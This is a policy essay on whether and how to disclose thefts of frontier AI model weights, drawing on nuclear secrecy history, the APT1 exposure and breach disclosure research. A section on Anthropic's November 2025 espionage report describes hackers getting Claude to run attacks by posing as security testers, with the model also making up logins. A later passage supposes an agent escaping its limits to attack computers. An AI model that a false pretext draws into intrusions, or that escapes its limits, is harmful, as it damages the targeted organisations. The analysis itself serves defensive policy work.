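In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the history. He and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had set rules for what it could contain. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces these rules. A fact had to be important for understanding the project or truly useful to scientists. Its release also depended on how much it mattered to making bombs and how easily outsiders could find it out. One test was whether fifteen people, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

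The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 public account of the atomic bomb project, included most of the physics. Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes how General Groves's side cut the work on the bomb's mechanism, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves wanted the metallurgy and chemistry left out because ordinary scientists could not repeat that work without materials they had no way to get. The published report omits implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, and has two paragraphs on the Hanford plutonium plant, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources.

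Smyth wanted the report because he thought citizens could not judge atomic policy without some information. Groves wanted it to set a clear boundary on what the thousands of people about to leave the project could say, and in his foreword he threatened anyone who crossed it with the Espionage Act. He also asked for more names in the text, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. Von Hippel also stresses the report's role in setting this boundary in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*. A developer that loses a model has a smaller version of Groves's problem, since hundreds of employees will hear about it and reporters will call them. A short public statement gives employees something they can safely repeat.

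### What the *Progressive* case showed

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no access to classified files. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Its lawyers argued, in briefs quoted by the New York Law Journal, that even Morland's original work could be secret.

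In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that building one takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches, and that even delaying such a weapon was valuable. He also reasoned that a court could later correct an order that wrongly silenced a magazine, while a nuclear war would be irreversible.

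The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unchanged in November. The magazine's editors claimed that the attempt to suppress the article had revealed far more technical information than the article contained. They had an interest in saying so, but the judge's public findings described the article as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything already in print, which would have been useful to a foreign weapons designer. A government that sued to suppress a leaked AI training method would also risk confirming that the leak was accurate.

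No appeals court ruled on whether the Act's control of private speech is constitutional. In practice, the government could control what private people published while they cooperated, but one refusal and a second source were enough to end that control.

### Secrets that a government classifies by decision

Conventional military information, such as a fighter's radar specifications, becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government usually owns the information or paid for the work that produced it, so when thieves take it from a contractor's computers, officials can largely decide what to disclose. In 2016, a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft. The Justice Department named the C-17 transport plane as a target but did not publish the stolen files.

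Frontier models fit neither system well, since the law doesn't make them secret from creation and officials usually can't classify them.

### Who owns the model and who could use it

Private AI developers own their secrets, so they are free to announce a theft. Officials are more constrained, because a federal employee who publishes a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. They can usually say that a theft occurred, but they may need the company's agreement to describe what the thief took, and the company may refuse for purely commercial reasons. A government that wants companies to be open about thefts therefore has to make openness less commercially damaging or require companies to report.

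Theft of model weights is harder to measure than theft of nuclear material. A spy can copy a bomb design and leave the original in place, just as a thief can with weights, but building the bomb also takes plutonium or enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh what remains in a store and calculate how much is missing. Developers have no such check for weights, and one that finds a stolen copy on a seized server can't be sure there isn't another. It should therefore disclose which systems the intruder reached and avoid promising that it has recovered the model. Because copying leaves nothing missing, the best evidence of theft will also often come from a spy inside the thief's organisation, so protecting sources will be a more common problem than it is with nuclear material.

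A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design. In 2024 RAND estimated the computing cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief needs good chips, which can be rented, but nothing as rare as plutonium. A warning therefore has to go out within days to limit misuse, and it should go to cloud companies because the thief may be their customer. Warnings about stolen know-how are less urgent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is of little use without computing power, data and engineers, although a thief who lacks them can sell the recipe to somebody who has them.

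The same model may write software for a bank and help an army plan operations. Nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which the 1946 Act's restrictions hindered. Congress loosened them in 1954 so that companies could build power reactors, relying on safeguards to keep reactors sold abroad from serving weapons programmes. AI's civilian uses came first, and a developer can't sell a service that it must hide. If a model is stolen, a bank that uses it has a fair claim to know, because attackers may be studying the copy for weaknesses. Officials should also separate the damage to the developer's business from the danger the copy poses to other people, since a huge commercial loss may involve no military danger.

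Nuclear weapons secrets concerned few laboratories and contractors, most of them already under government security rules. If officials had told the public in 1950 that a spy had stolen an implosion design, few citizens could have done anything to protect themselves. After a model theft, by contrast, other developers and data centres can look for the same intruder, and software companies can fix the kinds of flaw that the model finds easily. These organisations are too numerous to clear for secret briefings, so an agency that expects to warn them should write an unclassified version alongside the secret report rather than lose weeks extracting one later.

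### How quickly an AI secret ages

Judge Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the United States first exploded one. AI secrets lose their value much faster. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching a model that took 1,000 units to train would take 125 units two years later.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the eight-month figure in 2024 from data that end in 2023, and gave a range of roughly five to fourteen months. The later cost of matching a model's performance depends heavily on where in that range the true figure falls. The table shows this cost for GPT-4, starting from the $78 million it reportedly cost to train and assuming that chip prices stay the same.

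| Time for the requirement to halve | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $15 million | $3 million | $0.1 million |
| 8 months | $28 million | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| 14 months | $43 million | $24 million | $7 million |

DeepSeek's V3 model allows a rough check of the eight-month rate. DeepSeek released V3 21 months after GPT-4 and reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run, and the model beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. The eight-month rate predicts about $13 million, and cheaper chips could account for some of the difference. More recent work supports a similar pace. Citing a paper from November 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, which would cut the original requirement to a ninth after two years. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argued in *On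 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain appears only in very large training runs, so smaller rivals may benefit less than the average suggests.

For a decision about secrecy, how soon anyone can download an equally capable model matters more than what it costs to train one. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A clear gap remained in September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and Xiaomi reported 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model. Index points don't convert neatly into months, so it would be unwise to count on a three-month lag.

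Suppose a thief copies a leading model in January and an equally capable open-weight model appears a year later. Officials can then no longer justify silence by citing the stolen model's capabilities, because anyone can download a model that does the same. They would need another reason, such as protecting an informant who is still in place. In the United States, officials who classify information must normally mark it for declassification after ten years if they can't set an earlier date. If the computing requirement kept halving every eight months, it would fall to about 1/33,000 of its starting level over those ten years. The trend may well not last that long, but a review after one year would suit a model theft much better than one after ten.

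Not everything about a theft becomes less sensitive on this schedule. An informant's name stays dangerous to disclose for as long as the informant or their family can be punished. Some training methods become obsolete within weeks, while others stay valuable for years and improve every later model. A stolen model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear, but that is a reason to warn the hospital.

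In November 1945 a committee of American scientists led by Tolman advised Groves on what else to declassify. According to Quist, its members thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty. AI moves fast enough that the equivalent of those five or ten years may now be one or two.

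### Announcing a theft without revealing the secret

Governments have announced thefts of nuclear secrets even under the strictest secrecy laws. Britain tried Klaus Fuchs in open court in March 1950. The public learned that he had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, but did not learn how to build a bomb. In 1999, the Cox Report, written by a congressional committee, similarly accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

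Judge Warren's reasoning in 1979 supports treating the fact of an incident separately from its technical details. He could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Similarly, voters need to know that someone stole a model's training code, but they don't need to see the code.

It is harder to disclose an incident without revealing a secret when the secret is that something exists. Quist calls the bombing of Hiroshima the first declassification of atomic information, because it showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. If a developer announced the theft of an unreleased model that could design new drugs unaided, its rivals would learn that such a model was possible. The developer could avoid this by announcing the theft of "an unreleased model" without describing what the model does.

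### Taking secret evidence to an international body

A government that wants other countries to act on a theft often has to show them evidence that it can't publish. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study this problem in nuclear affairs and call it a disclosure dilemma. Publishing intelligence about a violation can bring pressure on the violator, but it also reveals how the violation was discovered, so the violator can adapt. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop the programme, but they kept quiet.

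In their view, releasing only the conclusion may give other governments too little detail to act on, and those governments have reason to doubt a claim from a country with a stake in the outcome. Sharing everything with a few close allies protects the source but leaves most countries unconvinced. They propose an international organisation that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it with its own experts and announces only its conclusions. It would need secure premises and staff, and a reputation for impartial technical work.

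The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for signs of secret weapons work, has worked this way. In February 1993 its director, Hans Blix, showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting. The agency's own samples had already suggested that North Korea was hiding plutonium, so board members did not have to rely on the Americans alone. The evidence convinced the board, but the board could not make North Korea open the sites, and North Korea soon announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

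Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, countries shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to know how much of the fall was due to confidentiality, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that such sharing is critical to verification, although it creates risks for both spies and inspectors.

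The arrangement also gives influence to countries with large intelligence services, since they choose which violations to report, and it can leave other members uninformed. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had been changing the agency's safeguards for a decade without explaining the changes even to its member states. Besides protecting sources, however, such secrecy may help preserve the rules themselves. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity often weakens international rules because it reveals how common violations are and makes them look more threatening. If Washington announced that three countries held stolen copies of the same model, a fourth might decide that it needed one too.

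No organisation does this work for AI. The largest obstacle is legal, because the IAEA checks promises that countries have made in treaties, and no comparable treaty forbids stealing a model. A technical body could still do part of the inspectors' job. A developer could give that body secret test questions to which only its own model gives certain odd answers. The body could then put the questions to a suspected copy and report whether the answers matched, without publishing the questions. This would work only if the suspected thief let outsiders use its model. The government AI institutes that began cooperating in an international network in 2024 have staff who could run such tests, but China is not in the network and would have little reason to trust the result.

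The newest channel for AI incidents connects the US and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other. The US government announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be valuable when an AI agent escapes its limits and attacks computers in the other country, because both governments would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. It is poorly suited to accusations of espionage, because American officials who complained about a stolen model would be showing their evidence to the government they suspected, with no neutral expert to judge the reply. They could still use it to deliver a private warning based on the developer's own logs, which would let Beijing act against a company without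 appearing to give in to public pressure.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Some people would still treat a few AI secrets much as the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs. Their best example is a model that could guide someone without expert training through making a biological weapon. Nobody can recall such a model once it has leaked, so Judge Warren's comparison of mistakes applies. Officials who have been too cautious can publish later, but they can't take back what they have published. Technical know-how can also matter as much as it did in 1940, when American scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Publishing it might have changed the German programme. Quist recounts that German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

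This is a good argument for silence about what a thief took, especially before a model's release. It is weaker afterwards, because rivals can learn what is possible from the released model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. Even where the argument holds, it doesn't require silence about the theft itself. It also applies to few models, since being expensive to train doesn't make a customer-service model as sensitive as a bomb design.

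A law that made AI research secret from its creation would go much further, restricting even a student who independently discovered a training method that a company was hiding. Cryptography research is probably a closer comparison to AI research than nuclear weapons research is, because it also happens outside government, has civilian uses and needs only computers. The House Committee on Government Operations examined cryptography alongside atomic secrets and secret inventions in a report to the 96th Congress. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to patent. It withdrew the order within months after he and his university protested. Civilian cryptography research continued in public and produced much of the encryption that now protects banks and AI developers.

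## Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more

Cryptographers publish their ciphers so that other experts can look for weaknesses, while armies hide the positions of their minefields. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains how both can be right. It sorts information into four groups according to how much publishing it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

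| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: the design of a widely used cipher |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a flaw that many companies have to fix |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A soldier who steps on a hidden mine learns about it too late, but a hacker can test a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure, so hiding how the firewall works does little to help the defender. Swire concluded that publication helps most when defenders are numerous, nobody can reach them all privately and nobody can order them to act. An army can pass a secret warning down its chain of command, but the customers of a compromised maintenance contractor have no such chain and may not know of one another.

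### What each side learns from a theft

Suppose again that a foreign laboratory has copied a model through a maintenance contractor's login. Once the developer has revoked the login, a bare notice of the theft gives the thief little information. It doesn't tell other developers what to look for, but it could prompt them to search records they had assumed were clean. Those developers may have been breached without knowing it. When Swire argued that protecting computers does not necessarily differ from protecting physical things, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, replied on a mailing list that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014) cites figures from the security firm Mandiant in which 63% of breached companies learned of the breach from an outsider.

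The method of the theft can help both sides more than any other part of the account. Other developers can check their own contractors, but other thieves can approach the same contractor, so it is safer to publish after the contractor has replaced its logins. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) add that publication most benefits attackers who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it themselves. A leading intelligence service would therefore learn little from an account of how somebody bribed a contractor, but a criminal group might learn more.

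Knowing who carried out an attack is of little use to most defenders. The name may tell a security team which earlier reports to read, because hacking groups reuse tools, but a developer would lock out a compromised contractor login whichever country was using it. Governments can respond to a name by imposing sanctions. Naming the attackers also tells them that someone traced the attack, and they can try to work out how. The security benefit of naming them therefore depends mainly on whether exposure deters anyone.

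Only part of a description of the damage helps defenders. When an AI model is stolen, banks that use it need to know which model was taken, but they have no use for an estimate of how much research time the thief saved. The thief's competitors could learn from that estimate that the model is worth stealing too.

### How long exposure disrupts an attacker

American officials often say that publishing intelligence about hackers "imposes costs" on them. This can mean that publication disrupts the hackers, who must replace the exposed servers and tools, or that it deters them from attacking again. Better defence is a separate effect, because it can protect a company even if the attackers carry on as before.

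The best-documented disruption followed Mandiant's February 2013 report on the Chinese military unit it called APT1. American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers the next year. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) states that three years earlier the firm had seen no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved, but this time it identified the unit. The firm also released more than 3,000 indicators, traces such as domain names and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own records. According to Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, the release also included descriptions of over 40 families of malicious software and a timeline of thefts from 141 victims since 2006. He wrote that Mandiant had accepted the risk of losing much of its ability to collect intelligence on the group.

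The group reacted within a day. Mandiant released the report at 10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 18 February, according to Essner's slides. On Tuesday the hackers stopped using their domains and changed the registration details, removed their tools from victims' networks, emptied their working folders, and installed new backdoors. A victim who started searching on Wednesday would have found less evidence than on Monday, and the published indicators would probably not have matched the new backdoors. Essner lists harder detection among the consequences of public disclosure.

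The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014) reports Mandiant's finding that the APT1 hackers changed only the infrastructure that the firm had exposed. Mandiant had withheld some indicators, and Essner says those did not change. A developer can take the same precaution by publishing enough for others to search with while withholding a few traces that will show where the intruder goes next.

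Mandiant measured APT1's return by counting sessions between hacked computers and the servers that controlled them, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014). It compared 2013 with the previous three years for both APT1 and APT12, which had reportedly hacked the *New York Times*. Both groups started later than usual after Chinese New Year. APT12 returned to its earlier level about 150 days after the newspaper described the intrusion, according to the passage quoted in The Hacker News' *APT Groups Return* (2014), and APT1 also resumed its activity. Essner says that within a year of the report, all the Chinese groups Mandiant followed were back to normal, with the same targets and techniques.

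So exposure seems to have gained defenders about five months, although that figure may be too high. Mandiant could count only the sessions it could see, and the hackers were moving to servers it might not yet have found. Essner claims that the newspaper's story did not stop intrusions while Mandiant's report did, which would suggest that the indicators mattered more than the publicity. But the two were published only 19 days apart, and the firm sold the kind of intelligence it was crediting.

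*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu et al., 2025), a much larger study, casts doubt on whether publishing indicators usually disrupts attackers. A partner organisation searched nearly a year of traffic records from several government networks for indicators that two leading firms had supplied to paying customers. The records reached back before each indicator's release, so the researchers could see whether attackers were still using a server when the firms listed it. About 248,000 indicators turned up within 50 days of their release. For 81% of them, the last sighting came before customers received the indicator, and the activity peaked about 30 days before publication.

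On any given day, the chance of seeing one of these indicators was about 21% before publication and 5% afterwards, but the decline had begun well before publication. When the researchers compared each indicator with its own earlier record and allowed for general trends, the drop associated with publication was 3.2 percentage points. They do not claim that publication caused this smaller drop.

The study is weaker evidence about spies than its size suggests. Nearly all the indicators were internet addresses, which attackers can easily replace, and the suppliers' information tied only 16 of them to espionage. Some of the matches were probably innocent traffic. A private feed is also a weaker test than a public report that names a military unit. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that attackers may abandon servers early because they expect exposure, in which case the practice of publishing would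 hinder them even if no single release did. Some groups also replace their infrastructure much more slowly. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) found an average lifetime of 591 days for domains used by APT10, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, so an old list might still help detect the group.

### Whether exposure deters the next theft

The case for deterrence usually starts with *Redline Drawn* (2016), a count of network intrusions published in June 2016 by FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or working for it. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) gives the total as 262 compromised networks, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports a drop from more than 70 intrusions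 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, which is consistent with the 90% fall over two years in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year after the APT1 report. The groups that Mandiant exposed had already returned to work by then, so the timing fits the May 2014 indictment better than the report. The decline began too early for the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi to have started it, though the agreement may have prolonged it. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes how John Carlin, who had run the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the indictment when he discussed the decline.

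But China was also changing for its own reasons. FireEye's first explanation was that Xi's military and domestic reforms were centralising control of hacking operations. Closing down officers' private sidelines and merging their units will reduce intrusions even without exposure from abroad. SC Magazine's *China cyber incursions drop but more focused* lists the reforms alongside public attention, the charges and the threat of sanctions, and their effects cannot be separated using the intrusion count. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that China was recalculating how to use cyber espionage, not necessarily giving it up. Thirteen groups stayed active after the 2015 agreement, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that their victims included American semiconductor firms.

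The way FireEye counted also matters. Its chart records the intrusions active in each month, so it must count a long one repeatedly. It shows 60 to 70 a month for much of 2014, although 262 intrusions over nearly three and a half years comes to only six or seven new ones a month. The line could therefore have fallen because victims were removing intruders who had been there for years, which would reflect better defence rather than deterrence. The chart would also miss intrusions from early 2016 that nobody had yet discovered, making the end of the line look too low.

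Whatever the cause, the restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement, and a month later American prosecutors charged two men they accused of working with APT10.

Other research gives little more support. Bouwman and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Columbia University students, based on interviews and earlier literature. It found that disclosure had not made any of the groups it examined stop altogether, though it may have pushed some to become more sophisticated. Bouwman and colleagues also cite the political scientist Ben Buchanan's view that hackers working for democratic governments seem to fear exposure most. American developers, however, mainly worry about other governments.

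Sharing information might also deter attackers by making their methods less reusable. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes an argument by the Harvard computer scientists Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith that an attacker who has spent money finding a flaw in common software wants to use it on many companies, and so will avoid a victim known to pass details to others. This deterrent depends on a reputation for sharing, which a developer can earn through private channels without naming anybody in public. Such a reputation would not discourage a spy who wants one particular model and does not need the method again.

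The record since 2013 gives little reason to expect publicity alone to deter thieves. Even if the 2014 indictment deterred anyone, it came with a threat of sanctions and was followed by negotiations between presidents. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted may still be right to rank a national deterrence strategy first.

### Whether defenders can use what they are told

Evidence about defence comes mostly from software flaws and stolen personal data. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on those they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure led attacks to start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. The comparison measures only attacks, so it does not capture everything defenders gained. In 2010, attack code for Internet Explorer circulated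 for a week before Microsoft released a patch, which shows the same danger.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a company can usually fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same is true in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A developer whose model weights have been stolen is in a similar position, because it cannot update the thief's copy. Other companies may still find it easy to fix the flaw that let the thief in.

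If the thief exploited a weakness specific to AI, the attack may be hard to describe usefully. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can inspect a flaw in public software, whereas outsiders often cannot reproduce an attack on an AI system without the confidential model or its data. A developer might therefore have to show its peers part of what it is trying to protect in order to warn them convincingly, a problem that does not arise if the thief used a contractor's stolen login.

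The best statistical evidence that telling victims reduces harm comes from research on identity theft. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 across American states, which adopted breach notification laws in different years. Comparing complaints before and after each law, it estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version, with data to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

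Complaints are an imperfect measure because many victims never complain. A law that draws attention to identity theft may lead more of them to do so, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The study also cannot show how the laws worked. People who receive a notice can cancel a card or watch their accounts, while companies may improve their security to avoid having to send one. An AI developer can't cancel a stolen model like a card, but the fear of an embarrassing notice should affect it much as it does a bank. That is a reason to require all developers to disclose, since those allowed to stay silent would lack this incentive.

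### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. The company wrote that in mid-September it had detected hackers using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that they had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The hackers had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences. Claude sometimes made things up, such as logins that did not work.

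The report left out internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints of the kind Mandiant had released by the thousand. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission and argued that the report should change almost nothing for defenders, because existing products would probably detect the freely available tools the hackers had used. Others complained that without technical evidence nobody could check the attribution or the estimate of how much Claude had done on its own.

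For a company defending its own network, this criticism is largely right. Anthropic might answer that it had detected the campaign about eight weeks earlier and that, if commercial feeds are any guide, the hackers would already have abandoned most of their servers. But a company that keeps its traffic records can still search them for an address from September to find out whether the hackers reached its network, which is why Bouwman and colleagues expect such searches to matter more as servers become shorter-lived. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations, but it could warn only those it had identified from what it could see of the attack.

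Other AI providers could do more with the report. It described customers who claim to be testing security, break an attack into harmless-looking tasks and keep up a pace no human could match, and a provider can search for that behaviour without having any internet addresses. Future attackers could also learn from the report that pretending to be a security tester had worked, and that Anthropic was now watching for it.

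The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had in fact made thousands of requests, often several per second. An error that large in a headline claim matters more when readers have no records to check the claim against. In December Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to House members about the campaign.

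### Applying this to a theft of weights

Most of this evidence comes from campaigns that lasted months or years, in which hackers returned to the same servers and the same victims. A thief who has copied a model's weights may already have everything he wanted, so he would lose little by abandoning his internet addresses if the developer published them. Exposure could still disrupt him if he is running the copy on rented chips, because the cloud company could close his account. To do that, the company would need a way to recognise the model or the customer more than it would need the addresses he used in the theft.

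Publication also looks weaker as a deterrent. A government deciding whether to steal a model worth a year of research is unlikely to be deterred by five months of disruption, which is about how long APT12 took to recover after the *New York Times* article. The threat of sanctions or of losing access to chips might deter it more. Publishing the evidence could help a government win support for those measures, but the deterrent effect would then come from the measures themselves.

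Of the arguments for publication, the argument that it improves defence carries over best to model theft, at least for information about the method. A contractor that let in one thief can let in another, whatever the thief wants. By Swire's reasoning, a private call may be enough to warn the few frontier developers, but not all the suppliers and data centres behind them. Developers also release new models every few months, so a thief who wants to keep up has to come back. Essner reports that in 2012 attackers kept targeting 38% of the companies in Mandiant's figures after those companies had removed them. It is therefore worth publishing how the thief got in once the developer has closed that route, even though the developer can't recover the stolen copy.

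### What data would settle it

Bouwman and colleagues describe an experiment that would show whether publication changes attackers' behaviour by releasing a random selection of indicators and withholding the rest. They acknowledge the ethical problem that somebody might suffer an attack that a withheld indicator would have revealed. A milder version would delay a random half of the indicators by a week. Researchers could then see whether attackers abandon exposed servers sooner than unexposed ones, and a firm could exempt any indicator linked to an attack in progress.

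Confirmed thefts of frontier weights are too rare for statistical analysis, but attempts to distill models are common enough. A provider that finds a thousand fraudulent accounts could share their details with other providers in random order, then record how soon each provider found matching accounts and whether the operators changed their methods. This would measure improved defence and disruption separately. Because the test would not require publication, a later public notice could show what publicity added.

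Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because a deterred attack produces no incident. Researchers would need to count attempted attacks, including failures, by the same method before and after an attacker was publicly exposed, and to do the same for similar attackers who were not exposed. Developers could supply some of this data if they recorded attempted intrusions by a common standard. An intelligence service with a source inside the attacker's organisation might have better evidence, such as what managers there said after the exposure, but could seldom publish it without endangering the source.

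## Whether AI developers disclose incidents without being required to

Most of what outsiders know about AI security incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them, often when state law arguably did not require it. New reporting duties will add little if companies nearly always disclose incidents voluntarily. But if they disclose an incident only when someone else is about to reveal it, the public record is a poor guide to how often thieves succeed.

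### What a company stands to gain or lose

Companies that disclose a cyber-attack are sued almost automatically, according to accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They think most companies that stay silent probably do so because they fear litigation, although the companies usually say the attack was too small to matter. Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that a company's stock returns drop briefly when the public learns of its first hack. Business customers who send an AI developer confidential documents could also move to a rival after it discloses an incident.

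A company that stays silent avoids these costs only if the attack remains secret. Customers also sue when someone else reveals an attack, and a company caught hiding one has to explain why it hid the attack as well as the attack itself. Frontier developers probably need credibility more than most companies do, because they ask governments to believe their warnings about dangerous models and foreign spies.

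The chance that outsiders will discover an undisclosed incident depends on the kind of incident. If a developer's agent breaks into another company, that company has its own logs. If thieves take card numbers, cardholders notice the charges. But if a spy copies notes on a training method, hardly anyone outside the developer could notice. A developer that followed only its own interests would therefore be fairly open about control incidents and much less open about espionage.

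### The attacks that companies hid

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied cyberattacks that companies had tried and failed to keep secret. They combined a commercial database of cyberattacks with a community-run one and found 276 attacks with complete data, on 156 listed companies, between 2010 and 2015. They then determined whether the company or an outsider had disclosed each attack first. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider disclosed it. The outsiders included customers whose data had been stolen and the hackers themselves.

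| | Attacks | Average share price change after 3 trading days, relative to the market | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider found it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Companies that hid an attack lost about five times as much of their value in the following month as companies that announced one. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers announce mild attacks and hide severe ones. Part of the larger fall could come from investors punishing the company for hiding the attack, and the researchers had mixed results when they tried to separate this from the effect of severity. Hidden attacks also scored higher on an independent severity index, but only slightly, at 4.9 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for announced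 attacks.

They also estimated how suspicious investors must be before silence stops paying. In a model that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye published in 1985, investors who hear nothing still mark the shares down a little, in case the company is hiding something. The markdown equals the probability that it is hiding an attack, *p*, multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack, *L*. A manager stays silent if admitting the attack would cost more than this markdown, so the largest loss that a manager will admit, *T*, is:

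*T* = *p* × *L*

Amir and colleagues used the 3.56% fall as *L*. They could not observe *T*, but if the losses that companies admit are spread evenly between zero and *T*, the average admitted loss of 0.72% is half of *T*. That makes *T* 1.44% and *p* about 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only once investors see a 40% chance that the company is hiding one. The 40% figure is uncertain. It falls to 20% under the least favourable assumption about how losses are spread, and it depends on the 0.72% average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is more certain that companies usually lose little by staying silent, because investors seldom have reason to be that suspicious.

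These numbers leave out attacks that nobody discovered, which could be milder or worse than the 47 that came out. The mix of attacks matters more for AI developers. About three-quarters of the 276 exposed confidential information such as card details and medical records, whose owners may notice the misuse. Amir and colleagues grouped intellectual property theft with attacks that shut down a service, in a smaller category. Outsiders are less likely to notice a stolen training method than a stolen card number, so companies probably hide a larger share of such thefts, although nobody has measured this.

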